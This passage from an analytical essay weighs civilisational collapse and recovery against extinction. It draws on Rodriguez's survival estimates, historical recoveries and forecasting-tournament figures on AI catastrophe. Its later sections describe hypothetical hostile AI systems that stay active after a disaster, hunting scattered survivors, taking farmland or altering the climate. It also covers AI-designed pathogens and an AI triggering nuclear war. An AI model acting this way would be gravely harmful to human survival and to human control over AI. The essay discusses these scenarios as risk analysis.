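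In another respect, 5,000 years is too optimistic. Jehn assumes good conditions throughout, including a climate as warm and stable as that of the past 11,700 years, and assumes that each step succeeds. He thinks the first step, to farming, has a low chance of happening again, because modern humans began farming only towards the end of their roughly 200,000 years of existence. The second happened many times, in places as far apart as China, Europe and the Americas, and he expects survivors with an agricultural base to manage it. The third, industrialisation, arguably happened once, in Britain, and spread from there. He guesses that humanity would probably return to pre-industrial levels in a few thousand years and is unsure whether it would get further.

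For existential-only accounting, this last doubt matters far more than the 5,000 years. On Bostrom's estimate, a delay that long is only about as bad as adding 0.0005 percentage points of existential risk. A long recovery matters mainly because another catastrophe could arrive before it is complete, which Beckstead calls a "risky stall". At the rates used earlier to illustrate such a stall, 5,000 years would add about 0.5 percentage points of risk if survivors faced only natural risks and almost 40 if they faced 1% per century, though people who have lost farming are unlikely to have working bioweapons. If industry never returns, the loss is permanent.

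### Disasters that killed millions without a collapse

Most of the AI disasters that a mass-casualty category would cover look more like a plague or a war than like the end of the Harappan cities. Several plagues and wars killed a larger share of people than the 1% in the pandemic example.

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and perhaps a tenth of everybody alive. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video by the channel A Happier World that summarises a chapter of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, says that Europe's population took two centuries to return to its old level, but that the plague did little to hold back Europe's technology or economy. How long Europe took to recover therefore depends on whether recovery means regaining lost population or lost technology.

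The city of Rome is an extreme example of the same ambiguity. It was the first city to pass a million inhabitants, shrank dramatically in the fifth century, and did not exceed its ancient peak until the 1930s. Italy had railways, electricity and an air force by then, so technology had recovered long before the city's population did.

The disasters of the twentieth century killed a smaller share of the world's population. By Beckstead's figures, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War each killed between 2% and 5% of humanity. The First World War killed roughly 1%, the same share as the AI-designed pandemic. A population growing 1% a year makes up such losses in one to five years.

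Losses in a single city could be much greater. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people, around 40% of those in the city, and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and some trains and water pumps were running, and within a decade the population had returned to its previous level. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) that most bombed Japanese cities regained their position relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years.

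These cases are good evidence that a society can keep going after losing a large part of its population, and that a city can do so after losing most of its buildings. If the only worry is that civilisation might fail to recover, they suggest a very low severity weight for a pandemic that kills 1% of people.

Past collapses are weaker evidence about later existential risk than about rebuilding, because we can learn little about politics or weapons from the number of people and buildings. The world needed only a few years of ordinary growth to replace the people who died in the Second World War, but governments at war also built the first nuclear weapons, which have threatened civilisation ever since. Beckstead's worry that catastrophes lead to arms races applies even when rebuilding is easy.

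### Why a global collapse would be different

In each of these cases, a functioning society remained nearby. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan, and the Kachi Plain had Persia. During the Bronze Age collapse, between about 1200 and 1150 BCE, the Hittite and Mycenaean Greek civilisations fell, but Egypt and Assyria survived, though weakened. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* states that no collapse so far has killed more than 20% of the world's population. After a global collapse, there might be no unaffected region to send food or engineers, or to preserve knowledge.

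Neighbours can also make things worse. Riris and colleagues mention the catastrophic depopulation of indigenous groups in the Americas over the centuries after Europeans arrived. Complex societies returned to those lands, but largely as colonies of the newcomers. A historian who calls this a recovery of the place leaves out most of the people who had lived there.

Past societies were also less dependent on one another. A fourteenth-century European village grew most of its own food, so the survivors of the plague could go on farming, with more land each. A modern city needs fuel, fertiliser, spare parts and medicines, which often come from other continents. A reader's comment on Jehn's post cites an estimate that the industrial food system uses about 13 calories of fossil energy for every calorie of food it produces. Losing half the population in the fourteenth century halved both the workforce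 and the number of people to feed, but losing the fuel supply now could greatly reduce food production while leaving just as many people to feed. Modern survivors would also have advantages, such as refined metal and many copies of scientific books. The next section covers studies of how they might use these.

Industrialisation is the step of recovery with the least historical evidence. It started only once and then spread, so there is no way to settle whether David Christian or Joel Mokyr is right about how inevitable it was. Jehn points out that people sometimes lack an invention only because nobody has had the idea. Europeans, for example, could have built wheelbarrows long before they did. People who had seen the ruins of the first industrial revolution would already have some of the ideas, which would make a second one easier. Most of the coal that was easiest to reach is gone, which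 would make it harder. No past case tests either effect, because no industrial society has lost its industry and had to rebuild it without outside help.

Even if past downturns were a fair guide to modern ones, there are too few of them to settle the question left open in the previous section, whether a survivable catastrophe has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of permanently ending progress. Suppose that all 154 downturns had ended in full recovery, which is more than the data show, and that they were independent of one another. With a 1% chance of permanent failure each time, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no failures. With a 0.01% chance, it would be about 98%. A perfect record would therefore favour the lower figure by less than five to one, and somebody who began by thinking 1% quite likely would have little reason to abandon it. Whether lesser catastrophes matter as much as extinction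 in Beckstead's comparison can depend on which figure is right.

### Belfield on what comes back

Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher, relates past collapses to humanity's future in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). The book looks for patterns in societies that fell or survived severe crises that might apply today. In a comment under the transcript of the A Happier World video, Belfield wrote that the chapter concludes that a collapse that leads to extinction and a collapse from which people never recover are both unlikely, but neither can be ruled out.

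Societies have usually become complex again after collapsing, so permanent failure seems unlikely. But past collapses differ too much from a modern global one to show that the chance of permanent failure is close to zero.

Belfield thinks it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's. MacAskill tentatively holds a similar worry. The historical studies partly support them. The areas Wand and Hoyer studied went through several sets of institutions as they grew more complex, and the Kachi Plain recovered under a foreign empire. This gives good reason to expect a rebuilt world to have different rulers and values. The complexity scores don't show whether these would be worse, because the scores measure things like scale and administration, on which an efficient tyranny could do very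 well.

Worse values after a recovery could matter more than the chance of never recovering. Suppose, using invented figures, that a global collapse has a 5% chance of being permanent, and that a world that does recover ends up 10% less valuable than ours would have been. The permanent cases reduce the future's expected value by 5%, and the worse values reduce it by another 9.5 percentage points (10% of the remaining 95%). Existential-only accounting would count the first loss as added existential risk and leave out the second, although the second is nearly twice as large.

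## Whether survivors of a modern catastrophe could rebuild

No global industrial collapse has happened, so researchers have to reason about its aftermath from scenarios. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She leaves out slower routes to extinction, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

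She read academic papers, interviewed experts and made rough calculations. She began most parts of the study by stating how long she had spent on them and what kinds of sources she had used. She spent 5 to 10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power systems, relying mostly on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews, and one hour on whether the last survivors would be too scattered to find one another. The hours she lists add up to between 13 and 23. Her figures are one careful person's guesses, and she calls the work a first step.

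### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez considers three scenarios, each much deadlier than the last.

| Scenario | People left alive | Other damage | Her rating of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 50% of people | 4 billion | None to buildings, roads or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| A nuclear war and nuclear winter kill 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
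| A war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | "Fairly unlikely" |

Each rating stands for a range of probabilities. A reader's comment on Rodriguez's study gives the range for the nuclear war as 1% to 10%, so "exceedingly unlikely" presumably means less than 1%. Rodriguez writes that the extra obstacles in the worst scenario raise her estimate by 10–20% over the nuclear war. If she means percentage points, her estimate of the chance of extinction in that scenario is between 11% and 30%. She calls extinction there "fairly likely" in one sentence of the study but unlikely in her summary and final judgement, and a commenter took the sentence for a slip.

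Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when between 80,000 and 8,000 people survive, meaning 99.999% to 99.9999% have died. This estimate doesn't yet include damage to the climate or infrastructure. With only tens of thousands of people left, bad harvests and natural disasters could wipe out every group.

These estimates matter even to someone who counts only existential catastrophes. If the nuclear war has a 1% to 10% chance of leading directly to extinction, that chance alone gives it a severity weight of roughly 0.01 to 0.1. A 2% chance of an AI system setting off such a war would then use up between 0.02 and 0.2 percentage points of a risk budget.

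### Feeding the survivors

In the pandemic scenario, Rodriguez doesn't expect a collapse. Four billion people with undamaged farms and power stations should be able to keep critical systems running in at least some regions, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation called *The Knowledge*, was more pessimistic, as were several systemic risk researchers at Princeton. They think that making the world economy more efficient has also made it fragile.

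Rodriguez describes an experiment in which volunteers each ran an imaginary power company that supplied ten cities. Some of them could move surplus power from one city to another. Sharing power saves money on ordinary days, but the companies that did it were 35 times more likely to black out all ten cities at once.

A commenter on the study argues that losing half the population wouldn't cause a collapse, because the survivors would need only half as much food and could farm the best half of the land and run the best half of the oil wells. They estimate that farming and energy make up about 15% of the world economy and say much of that goes on luxuries, so there would be plenty of spare workers. Another reader replied that in a pandemic heading towards 50% deaths, people probably wouldn't turn up to work in critical industries, and that the military couldn't replace them.

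The first commenter shows that there would be enough workers, but not that they would come to work. If fear keeps them at home, a pandemic could cause a collapse while killing far fewer than half of all people, a possibility Rodriguez raises in a footnote.

Luisa Rodriguez estimates that if critical systems failed, the supplies left in shops and stores would feed billions of people for several months to a year. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), she gave a much shorter estimate of a few days to a couple of weeks. Either way, most of the four billion survivors of the initial catastrophe would die. She expects 10 to 100 million people to survive the violent competition for food.

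Those people would then have what Dartnell calls a grace period, between a year and a decade in which they could live on what remained in shops, pharmacies and petrol stations while they learned to farm. The Earth can support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, and possibly as many as three billion people who farm without modern industry, so the number still alive after the grace period would depend heavily on how many had learned to farm.

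Learning to survive is harder than it sounds. In the nineteenth century, more than 100 well-supplied explorers on the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic. They slowly died in a place where the Inuit lived well, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez checked a bestselling survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved expeditions like this one. But a starving family that has to learn from a handbook is still worse off than one that already has the skills.

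Her better argument is that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If the pandemic killed half of them and only a tenth of the survivors could keep farming, more than 50 million people would still know how to feed themselves without global supply chains.

She seems to have become less pessimistic about violence. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after hurricanes and earthquakes, but in the study she doubted that they would if no help was coming. In the interview she put more weight on cooperation, because people who farm together produce more food than people who rob one another, and robbers depend on others to produce what they steal.

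The nuclear war is a harder test because it damages farming. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Rodriguez thinks farming would still be possible in New Zealand and Australia, and perhaps in South America and Central Africa. The cold would last ten years at most. She expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive, but with a range that wide, we can conclude little more than that some people would.

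Radioactive fallout would kill many more people, but it would not reach everyone. In the largest war researchers have modelled, with 10,000 megatons of explosives, lethal fallout covers about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals now hold closer to 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales the area down to 7.5%. That area could include the homes of billions of people, but whole continents in the south would be almost untouched.

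One commenter thought even a 1% chance of extinction was too high an estimate for a catastrophe that left 800 million survivors. About as many people were alive in 1750, and the yields of some major crops have risen by more than 600% since then. But much of that rise depends on fertiliser and machinery that survivors might not have.

### How few people are enough

A catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone, because if too few people survive, they can die out from inbreeding and bad luck. The minimum viable population is the smallest one that can be expected to last, and Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A group of 800, within that range, would be 0.00001% of everyone alive today.

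The lower figure comes from the economist Robin Hanson. He pointed out that groups of about seventy people seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas, and assumed that a hundred people living close together could repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez also cites the roughly 350 people from whom 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend. Ashkenazi Jews have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly.

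These examples are about genetic diversity. A commenter objected that biologists normally use the term more broadly, for a population large enough to also withstand natural disasters and chance swings in births and deaths. By that standard a hundred people would probably be too few, because one bad winter could kill them all. We can also study the small bands that colonised new lands only because their descendants survived, and we don't know how many similar bands died out.

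The survivors also have to live near one another. In the worst scenario, 800,000 people could be scattered over the Earth in 80,000 bands of ten. Rodriguez calculated that each band of ten would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another, and each band of a hundred an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She assumes that people are evenly spread and looking for one another, and she ignores mountains and oceans.

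Survivors would be more likely to meet because they would gather at rivers, roads and the ruins of cities, and they could light beacons or repair radios. Rodriguez thinks they could also drive for five to ten years before fuel went bad, although a commenter says that petrol lasts only three to six months. The main danger is that people would avoid strangers for fear of infection. For this to cause extinction, thousands of separate groups would all have to avoid each other for a generation, even though larger groups would farm better and defend themselves more easily. Rodriguez finds that extremely unlikely.

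### Many groups and a single cause

Most of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the fact that humanity goes extinct only if every group does. She shows this with a simple calculation. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 8 million people in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If what happens to one group doesn't affect the others, the chance that all of them die out is

$$0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$$

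Humanity would then be slightly more likely to survive than not, even though each group would almost certainly die out. Rodriguez thinks a 99% chance of dying out is far too pessimistic for a group as large as 100,000. At 90%, humanity's chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 4,600.

The chance of extinction also depends on how the survivors are grouped. If each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the same 8 million people have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in 800 groups of 10,000, and a 92% chance in eight groups of a million. The smaller groups look safer only because the calculation gives every group the same chance of dying out, whatever its size. In reality, a group of 10,000 would be easier to wipe out than a group of a million.

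The larger problem is the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If the 80 groups live in eight regions of ten, and whatever destroys one group destroys every group in its region, there are only eight separate chances of survival. The probability of extinction then rises from 45% to 92%. If all 80 groups share a single fate, it is 99%.

Shared causes make even more difference when each group's prospects are better. Suppose that each group has a 90% chance of dying out overall, but that part of this risk comes from one cause that would kill every group, such as a climate in which crops fail everywhere. Holding each group's total risk at 90%, we get:

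| Chance that one cause kills every group | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |

If a single cause could destroy every group of survivors, extinction is almost exactly as likely as that cause. The number of groups barely matters, because having more of them protects humanity only against dangers that strike each group separately.

Rodriguez warns that her calculations understate the risk if groups' fates are linked. She thinks it is fair to assume they are independent because survivors would spread out in search of food and travel little, so a drought or an epidemic in one place would not affect other places. She accepts that a nuclear winter would affect everybody to some degree, and that people who had lived through the same horrors might all find it hard to trust one another.

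A commenter raised another difficulty with Rodriguez's pandemic scenario, in which she expects conflict to cut the population from 4 billion to between 10 and 100 million. If 50 million remained, 98.75% of the people who lived through the pandemic would have died. Yet she calls it implausible that a group could have a 99% chance of being wiped out. Both claims can be true, because a group can lose nearly all its members and still have enough left to recover, but the conflict she predicts makes such a high chance of being wiped out easier to believe.

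The commenter suggested starting the calculation with the people left after the conflict, but that would change little on her assumptions. If only 800,000 people survived, in 80 groups of 10,000 that each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance of extinction would again be about 1 in 4,600.

### Getting industry back

Survivors of a catastrophe might never regain modern technology. Rodriguez wrote an unfinished study of this question in 2019 and 2020. When she released it in 2022, she warned that some parts were likely to be substantially wrong and said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main new worry was that global warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures might take hundreds of thousands of years to come back down.

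Her study starts from a deliberately bad position, in which people have lost both industry and farming. She expects farming to return quickly, since several peoples invented it independently after the last ice age. Industry is harder to predict because it began only once. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines by the eleventh century, but historians disagree about whether it or the Roman Empire came close to an industrial revolution.

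Rodriguez's best guess is that a farming society would take 10,000 years on average to industrialise if history ran again, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000 years. She then asks how much faster people would industrialise if they lived among the ruins of an earlier industrial world.

| What survivors would have | How many times faster they would industrialise |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
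| Knowledge, mostly from books | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Multiplying these together makes recovery between 3 and 90 times faster. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. She was more confident in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, where she said it would probably take a couple of thousand years at most.

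More than half of this acceleration comes from institutions and values, the factor she calls "very speculative". Without it, the other factors multiply to between 0.5 and 9, so at the low end survivors would industrialise more slowly than people did the first time. This weakness matters because a collapse that ended in rule by warlords could preserve plenty of books and scrap metal while destroying the institutions needed to make good use of them.

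Rodriguez also asks whether humanity would last long enough to finish rebuilding. She uses the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate the risk of natural extinction at about 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering before a natural disaster wiped it out. But if survivors inherited modern weapons and faced the 1% risk per century from the earlier example of a risky stall, they would have about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 4% chance of lasting 33,000.

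### Books, machines and lost skills

Survivors would have many advantages that the first industrialists lacked. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. Even a few of these libraries would preserve knowledge of germ theory, crop rotation and basic chemistry.

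The most important knowledge also tends to be the most common. Rodriguez pointed out to Wiblin that there are far fewer brain surgeons than general practitioners, and that survivors would need the general practitioners more. She looked for vital skills rare enough for a catastrophe to wipe out, but found no clear example. She thinks a catastrophe would have to kill around 99.99% of people before such losses became certain, though she admitted she didn't know enough about how critical infrastructure works to be sure.

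People have improvised well under pressure. Civilians in the Bosnian War put car parts in rivers to generate electricity, and prisoners of war in the 1940s built radio receivers out of razor blades, pencils and tinfoil. After the Soviet Union fell, Cuba bred oxen to replace the machinery it could no longer run. But all of these people had grown up with the technology they were replacing and would have known what a working radio or generator could do, while the great-grandchildren of a catastrophe's survivors might not.

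Knowledge can disappear even when the things made with it survive. The Romans' Pantheon remained standing, but builders did not make comparable concrete again until the early nineteenth century. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up a little worse than their teacher, and a skill survives only if there are enough pupils for one or two to surpass the teacher. Rodriguez gives the example of a group of Tasmanians who lost the ability to make fire and had to fetch it from their neighbours.

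Populations can grow back quickly. At 2.2% a year, the fastest global growth rate on record, a population grows about tenfold in a century. At the rate of early farming societies, Rodriguez says, a population that had lost 90% of its people would recover in about 240 years. At these two rates, 800,000 people would become 8 billion in roughly 420 or 960 years, so populations small enough to lose skills might not stay small for long.

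### Coal, oil and metal

Fuel is the resource that worries people most, because industrial societies have already used up much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach, and what remains often requires deep mines or offshore rigs. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treats this danger as a reason to leave some easily mined coal in the ground.

Rodriguez thinks survivors could use other sources of energy. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and comes from trees, which grow back. Early industrialists preferred coal largely because it was easier to get. Water wheels and windmills can also generate electricity, and researchers who attached a generator to a traditional windmill produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. The average European uses about 40,000 a year, counting all forms of energy, so one such windmill would support roughly one person at a modern European standard of living.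 A society could reach nineteenth-century comfort on far less energy, but it couldn't run today's economy this way.

Metal is less of a problem, because people have already mined and refined huge amounts of it. Survivors could melt down cars and girders for generations before they needed to reopen a mine. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since copied him. Ready-made parts would save even more time. For example, survivors might find precision screws in abandoned workshops, which engineers took two or three centuries to perfect.

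Other materials fall somewhere between the two. Sulphur, which chemists need for the acid used in fertiliser and batteries, once came from volcanic deposits that were easy to dig. Most of those are gone, but survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, if they understood enough chemistry. As with coal, the sources that remain take more knowledge to use. Rodriguez guesses that resources and leftover goods together could either halve the speed of recovery or raise it by half, a range that fairly reflects how little anyone knows about their net effect.

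### The pessimists' case

The strongest case for pessimism combines these obstacles. Industrialisation may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, a culture of experiment and secure property in one place. Survivors would lack the cheap coal, and a violent collapse might destroy the other two.

Without cheap energy, any increase in food would mostly go to feeding a larger population. Farmers who live close to starvation also have good reason not to risk a harvest on a new method. Pre-industrial societies were stuck this way for thousands of years. Books would help people improve their farming, but they wouldn't guarantee that output kept growing faster than the population.

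People might also lose the habit of making things. A commenter on Rodriguez's study suggested that the first generations would live by scavenging, which leaves fewer goods each year and teaches few useful skills. The commenter compared this with the former Soviet Union, where people could sometimes earn more by selling a factory for scrap than by running it. Guns would last for decades and be easier to get than machine tools, which would favour warlords over engineers.

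Finally, survivors might face worse conditions than people have over the past 10,000 years. Warming might ruin farmland, or a lingering disease might keep survivors from living in towns, which people need in order to specialise.

These arguments rule out near-certainty that industry would return, but they give weaker support to the claim that it never would, because each obstacle only has to be overcome once. If one society combined water power, scrap metal and a good library, it would soon have better weapons, so its neighbours would have a reason to catch up as well as an example to copy. Hostility to technology would also have to last everywhere to prevent recovery. Permanent stagnation requires something that holds back every society for as long as people exist, and a lasting change in the climate is more likely to do that than a shortage of coal.

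### Which AI disasters fit these scenarios

Rodriguez's scenarios are about pandemics and wars that do their damage and then stop. Some AI disasters would be like that and some wouldn't.

| AI disaster | Nearest scenario | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed pathogen kills 80 million people | The pandemic, but far milder | 1% of people die instead of 50% |
| An AI-designed pathogen kills half of humanity | The pandemic | Somebody may release it again |
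| An AI system in a military sets off a nuclear war | The nuclear war | Very little, if the AI system does nothing more |
| An AI-run cyberattack takes down power grids everywhere | None | Almost everybody is alive at first, and food runs out quickly |
| Humans lose control of AI systems that remain hostile | None | The cause of the disaster is still there |

The pandemic with 80 million deaths is far smaller than any catastrophe Rodriguez considered, so her study gives almost no reason to fear it would lead directly to extinction.

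In the cyberattack, the systems fail before most of the deaths occur, the reverse of her usual order. The supplies in her scenario would have to feed 8 billion people instead of 4 billion, so they would last about half as long. But the engineers would all be alive and most of the equipment undamaged. If they restored power within weeks, there might be few deaths. If they couldn't, billions might starve, but the 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers would be among the least affected. Such a disaster could kill an enormous number of people without coming close to extinction.

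### A pathogen that reaches everywhere

Rodriguez relies heavily on catastrophes leaving some places almost untouched, which she says natural disasters and nuclear wars nearly always do. She also doubts that a pathogen could reach every group of survivors, because people would travel little after a collapse. This is a good reason to think that a disease released after the collapse would die out, but a disease could also spread beforehand, while aeroplanes were still flying. An engineered virus whose symptoms appeared late, or one that attackers released in many cities at once, could reach nearly every region before any country closed its borders.

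If a disease killed 99.99% of people everywhere, a city of 10 million would have 1,000 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. Only the largest cities would hold groups of a thousand or more. Those cities would have the most food and books, but also the most bodies and the greatest risk of infection, and few skilled farmers live there. Survivors elsewhere would have to find one another before they could form a lasting group.

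Even so, a pathogen alone would leave buildings, machines and the climate intact, and the remaining supplies would last each survivor a very long time. To cause extinction, it would probably have to kill well over 99.99% of people, or persist in animals or the environment and infect later generations. If it persisted, Rodriguez's worry that groups would avoid one another would become much more serious, because they would have good reason to do so for more than a few years. Each new outbreak could also threaten several groups at once, so calculations that treat their chances of survival as independent would be misleading.

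### Survivors who depend on AI

By the time of a disaster, AI systems might run farms, power grids and hospitals, with few people who understand the details. Rodriguez is optimistic about knowledge surviving because she assumes that thousands of people would still have each important skill. She notes that no single person knows how to run a power grid, and relies on manuals and the many workers who each know one step. If those workers had retired without training successors, a catastrophe that disabled the AI systems could destroy the skill even if it killed no one.

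Common software would also make regions more likely to fail together. The volunteers who shared power between cities made all ten more likely to fail at once, and hospitals or grids that ran on the same few AI models might face the same risk. A fault in one model could appear everywhere on the same day, leaving no untouched region to send help.

Dependence on AI affects rebuilding much more than survival. Subsistence farmers don't rely on AI systems, and libraries would still hold textbooks written before people handed the work over to AI. AI could also speed up recovery. A capable model on a laptop with a solar panel could explain crop rotation or help diagnose an infection in many languages, for as long as the hardware lasted. Governments could prepare for much of this by keeping some people trained to run essential services by hand and by storing manuals on paper.

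### An AI system that is still active

The hostile AI system is the clearest departure from Rodriguez's assumptions. She argues that weapons of mass destruction probably couldn't kill every survivor of a nuclear war, because small bands scattered across the world are hard to target and people without modern transport couldn't reach them. An AI system with satellites, aircraft and factories could target and reach them. In the long comment under Rodriguez's study, the commenter makes a similar point about war between humans, expecting most of the extinction risk from future wars to come from vastly larger arsenals, including billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers.

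Scattering gives much less protection against such an opponent. The grace period doesn't help either, since groups that gather at cities and light beacons to find one another would be showing the AI system where they are. The system could also make life impossible for every group at once without hunting anyone, by using the best farmland for its own purposes or changing the climate to suit its machines.

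However, an AI system needs electricity, spare parts and new chips. If critical systems had failed everywhere for more than six months, the AI might stop working before the survivors ran out of food. The danger is that human society collapses while the AI's supplies continue. That would require robots that could maintain power stations and factories without people, or humans willing to do it. An AI that attacked before it had either might cause a terrible but recoverable disaster, which would fall in the middle ground that Muehlhauser expected to be nearly empty.

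Another commenter on Rodriguez's study thought that a partial collapse might be riskier than a complete one, even without a hostile AI, because some groups could still use weapons of mass destruction after treaties and the balance of power had gone. AI strengthens this argument. A surviving government with working data centres and armed drones could dominate neighbours that had lost both and keep control while it rebuilt.

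The same number of survivors can face very different risks of extinction. Suppose that two AI disasters each leave 8 million people alive in 80 groups, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. In the first, a war has ended and the AI systems involved no longer work. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance of extinction is about 0.02%. In the second, an AI system remains active and has a 50% chance of finding or starving every group, so the chance of extinction is at least 50%.

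## Forecasts and models that compare catastrophes with extinction

Muehlhauser expected few AI disasters to fall between those that people contain and those that kill everyone. Forecasters have since estimated the probability of disasters in this range, and one writer has modelled how bad a collapse would be compared with extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in fields related to existential risk. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the Institute gave prizes for good arguments.

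Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward the person who made it, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants also guess what the other experts and superforecasters will predict, and they earn more if they guess accurately.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of all humans within five years, which is about 800 million people today. By Beckstead's figures, neither the 1918 flu nor the Second World War would qualify, and the AI-designed pandemic that kills 80 million people would be ten times too small. The organisers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. Rodriguez's minimum viable population is lower than 5,000, though she thinks so few survivors of a global catastrophe would probably die out.

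The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these median forecasts for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

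The experts' median forecasts make an AI catastrophe 4 times as likely as extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' make it 5.6 times as likely. Extinction would nearly always count as a catastrophe too, so an AI catastrophe would leave at least 5,000 people alive about three-quarters of the time on the experts' figures and over four-fifths of the time on the superforecasters'. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI disasters are either contained or total.

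The claim does better as a comparison between AI and other dangers. The superforecasters also gave medians for other risks by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

On these forecasts, an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. This supports Muehlhauser's claim that AI is unusually likely to kill everyone if it kills hundreds of millions, though extinction is still the less likely result of an AI catastrophe.

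We can use the same figures to estimate how large a severity weight would have to be to change a decision. The superforecasters' medians imply a 1.75% chance of an AI catastrophe short of extinction. These lesser catastrophes would need an average weight of about 0.22 to equal the expected harm of extinction by AI. On the experts' figures, the weight would be 0.33. For nuclear risks, a weight of only 0.02 would be enough, because catastrophe is forecast to be much more likely than extinction.

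The weight also determines which danger is worse. By the superforecasters' figures, AI is about five times as serious as nuclear war if only extinction counts, but nuclear war is more serious if every lesser catastrophe has a weight above 0.14.

The superforecasters gave mixed answers about priorities. When the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, they gave AI the largest share. When it asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, they put nuclear war first and AI second. The Institute suggests the answers may differ because the superforecasters thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the time, which is separate from how bad they thought each risk was.

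### Why forecasters separate the two

The participants' written arguments include reasons why an AI catastrophe might stop short of extinction. Those who gave low forecasts said that millions of people live in very remote places, and that killing them would take an AI system a lot of effort for little gain. They also expected humans to defend themselves, and some thought AI systems might look for resources in space.

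Those who gave high forecasts replied that AI systems might kill remote people without hunting for them. A system could use up resources that humans need or change the environment to suit itself, for example by cooling the planet. AI systems might also fight one another, with humans as collateral damage. A single success would cause extinction, however many earlier attempts people had defeated.

The disagreement is largely about the AI's goals and whether it is still active after the first wave of deaths. The low forecasts fit better for an AI-designed virus with no AI system directing it. The tournament combined every kind of AI disaster in one question, so the 4-to-1 ratio averages over cases that probably differ a lot.

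### What the medians can support

Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe can mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 0.5%. The medians are 2% and 0.5%, so extinction seems to account for a quarter of the risk of catastrophe. Yet two of the three forecasters put its share at a twentieth. Each forecaster's own ratio would be a better guide.

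The tournament's questions also left out existential catastrophes that kill few people, such as a permanent AI-run dictatorship. If such outcomes are likely, existential-only accounting would include much more risk than the extinction figures cover.

The participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts, the top fifth by reciprocal score, gave forecasts with a wider gap between catastrophe and extinction. The 16 superforecasters in this group had medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 21. The five AI experts had medians of 3% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 12, though five people is a tiny sample. The superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts with one another.

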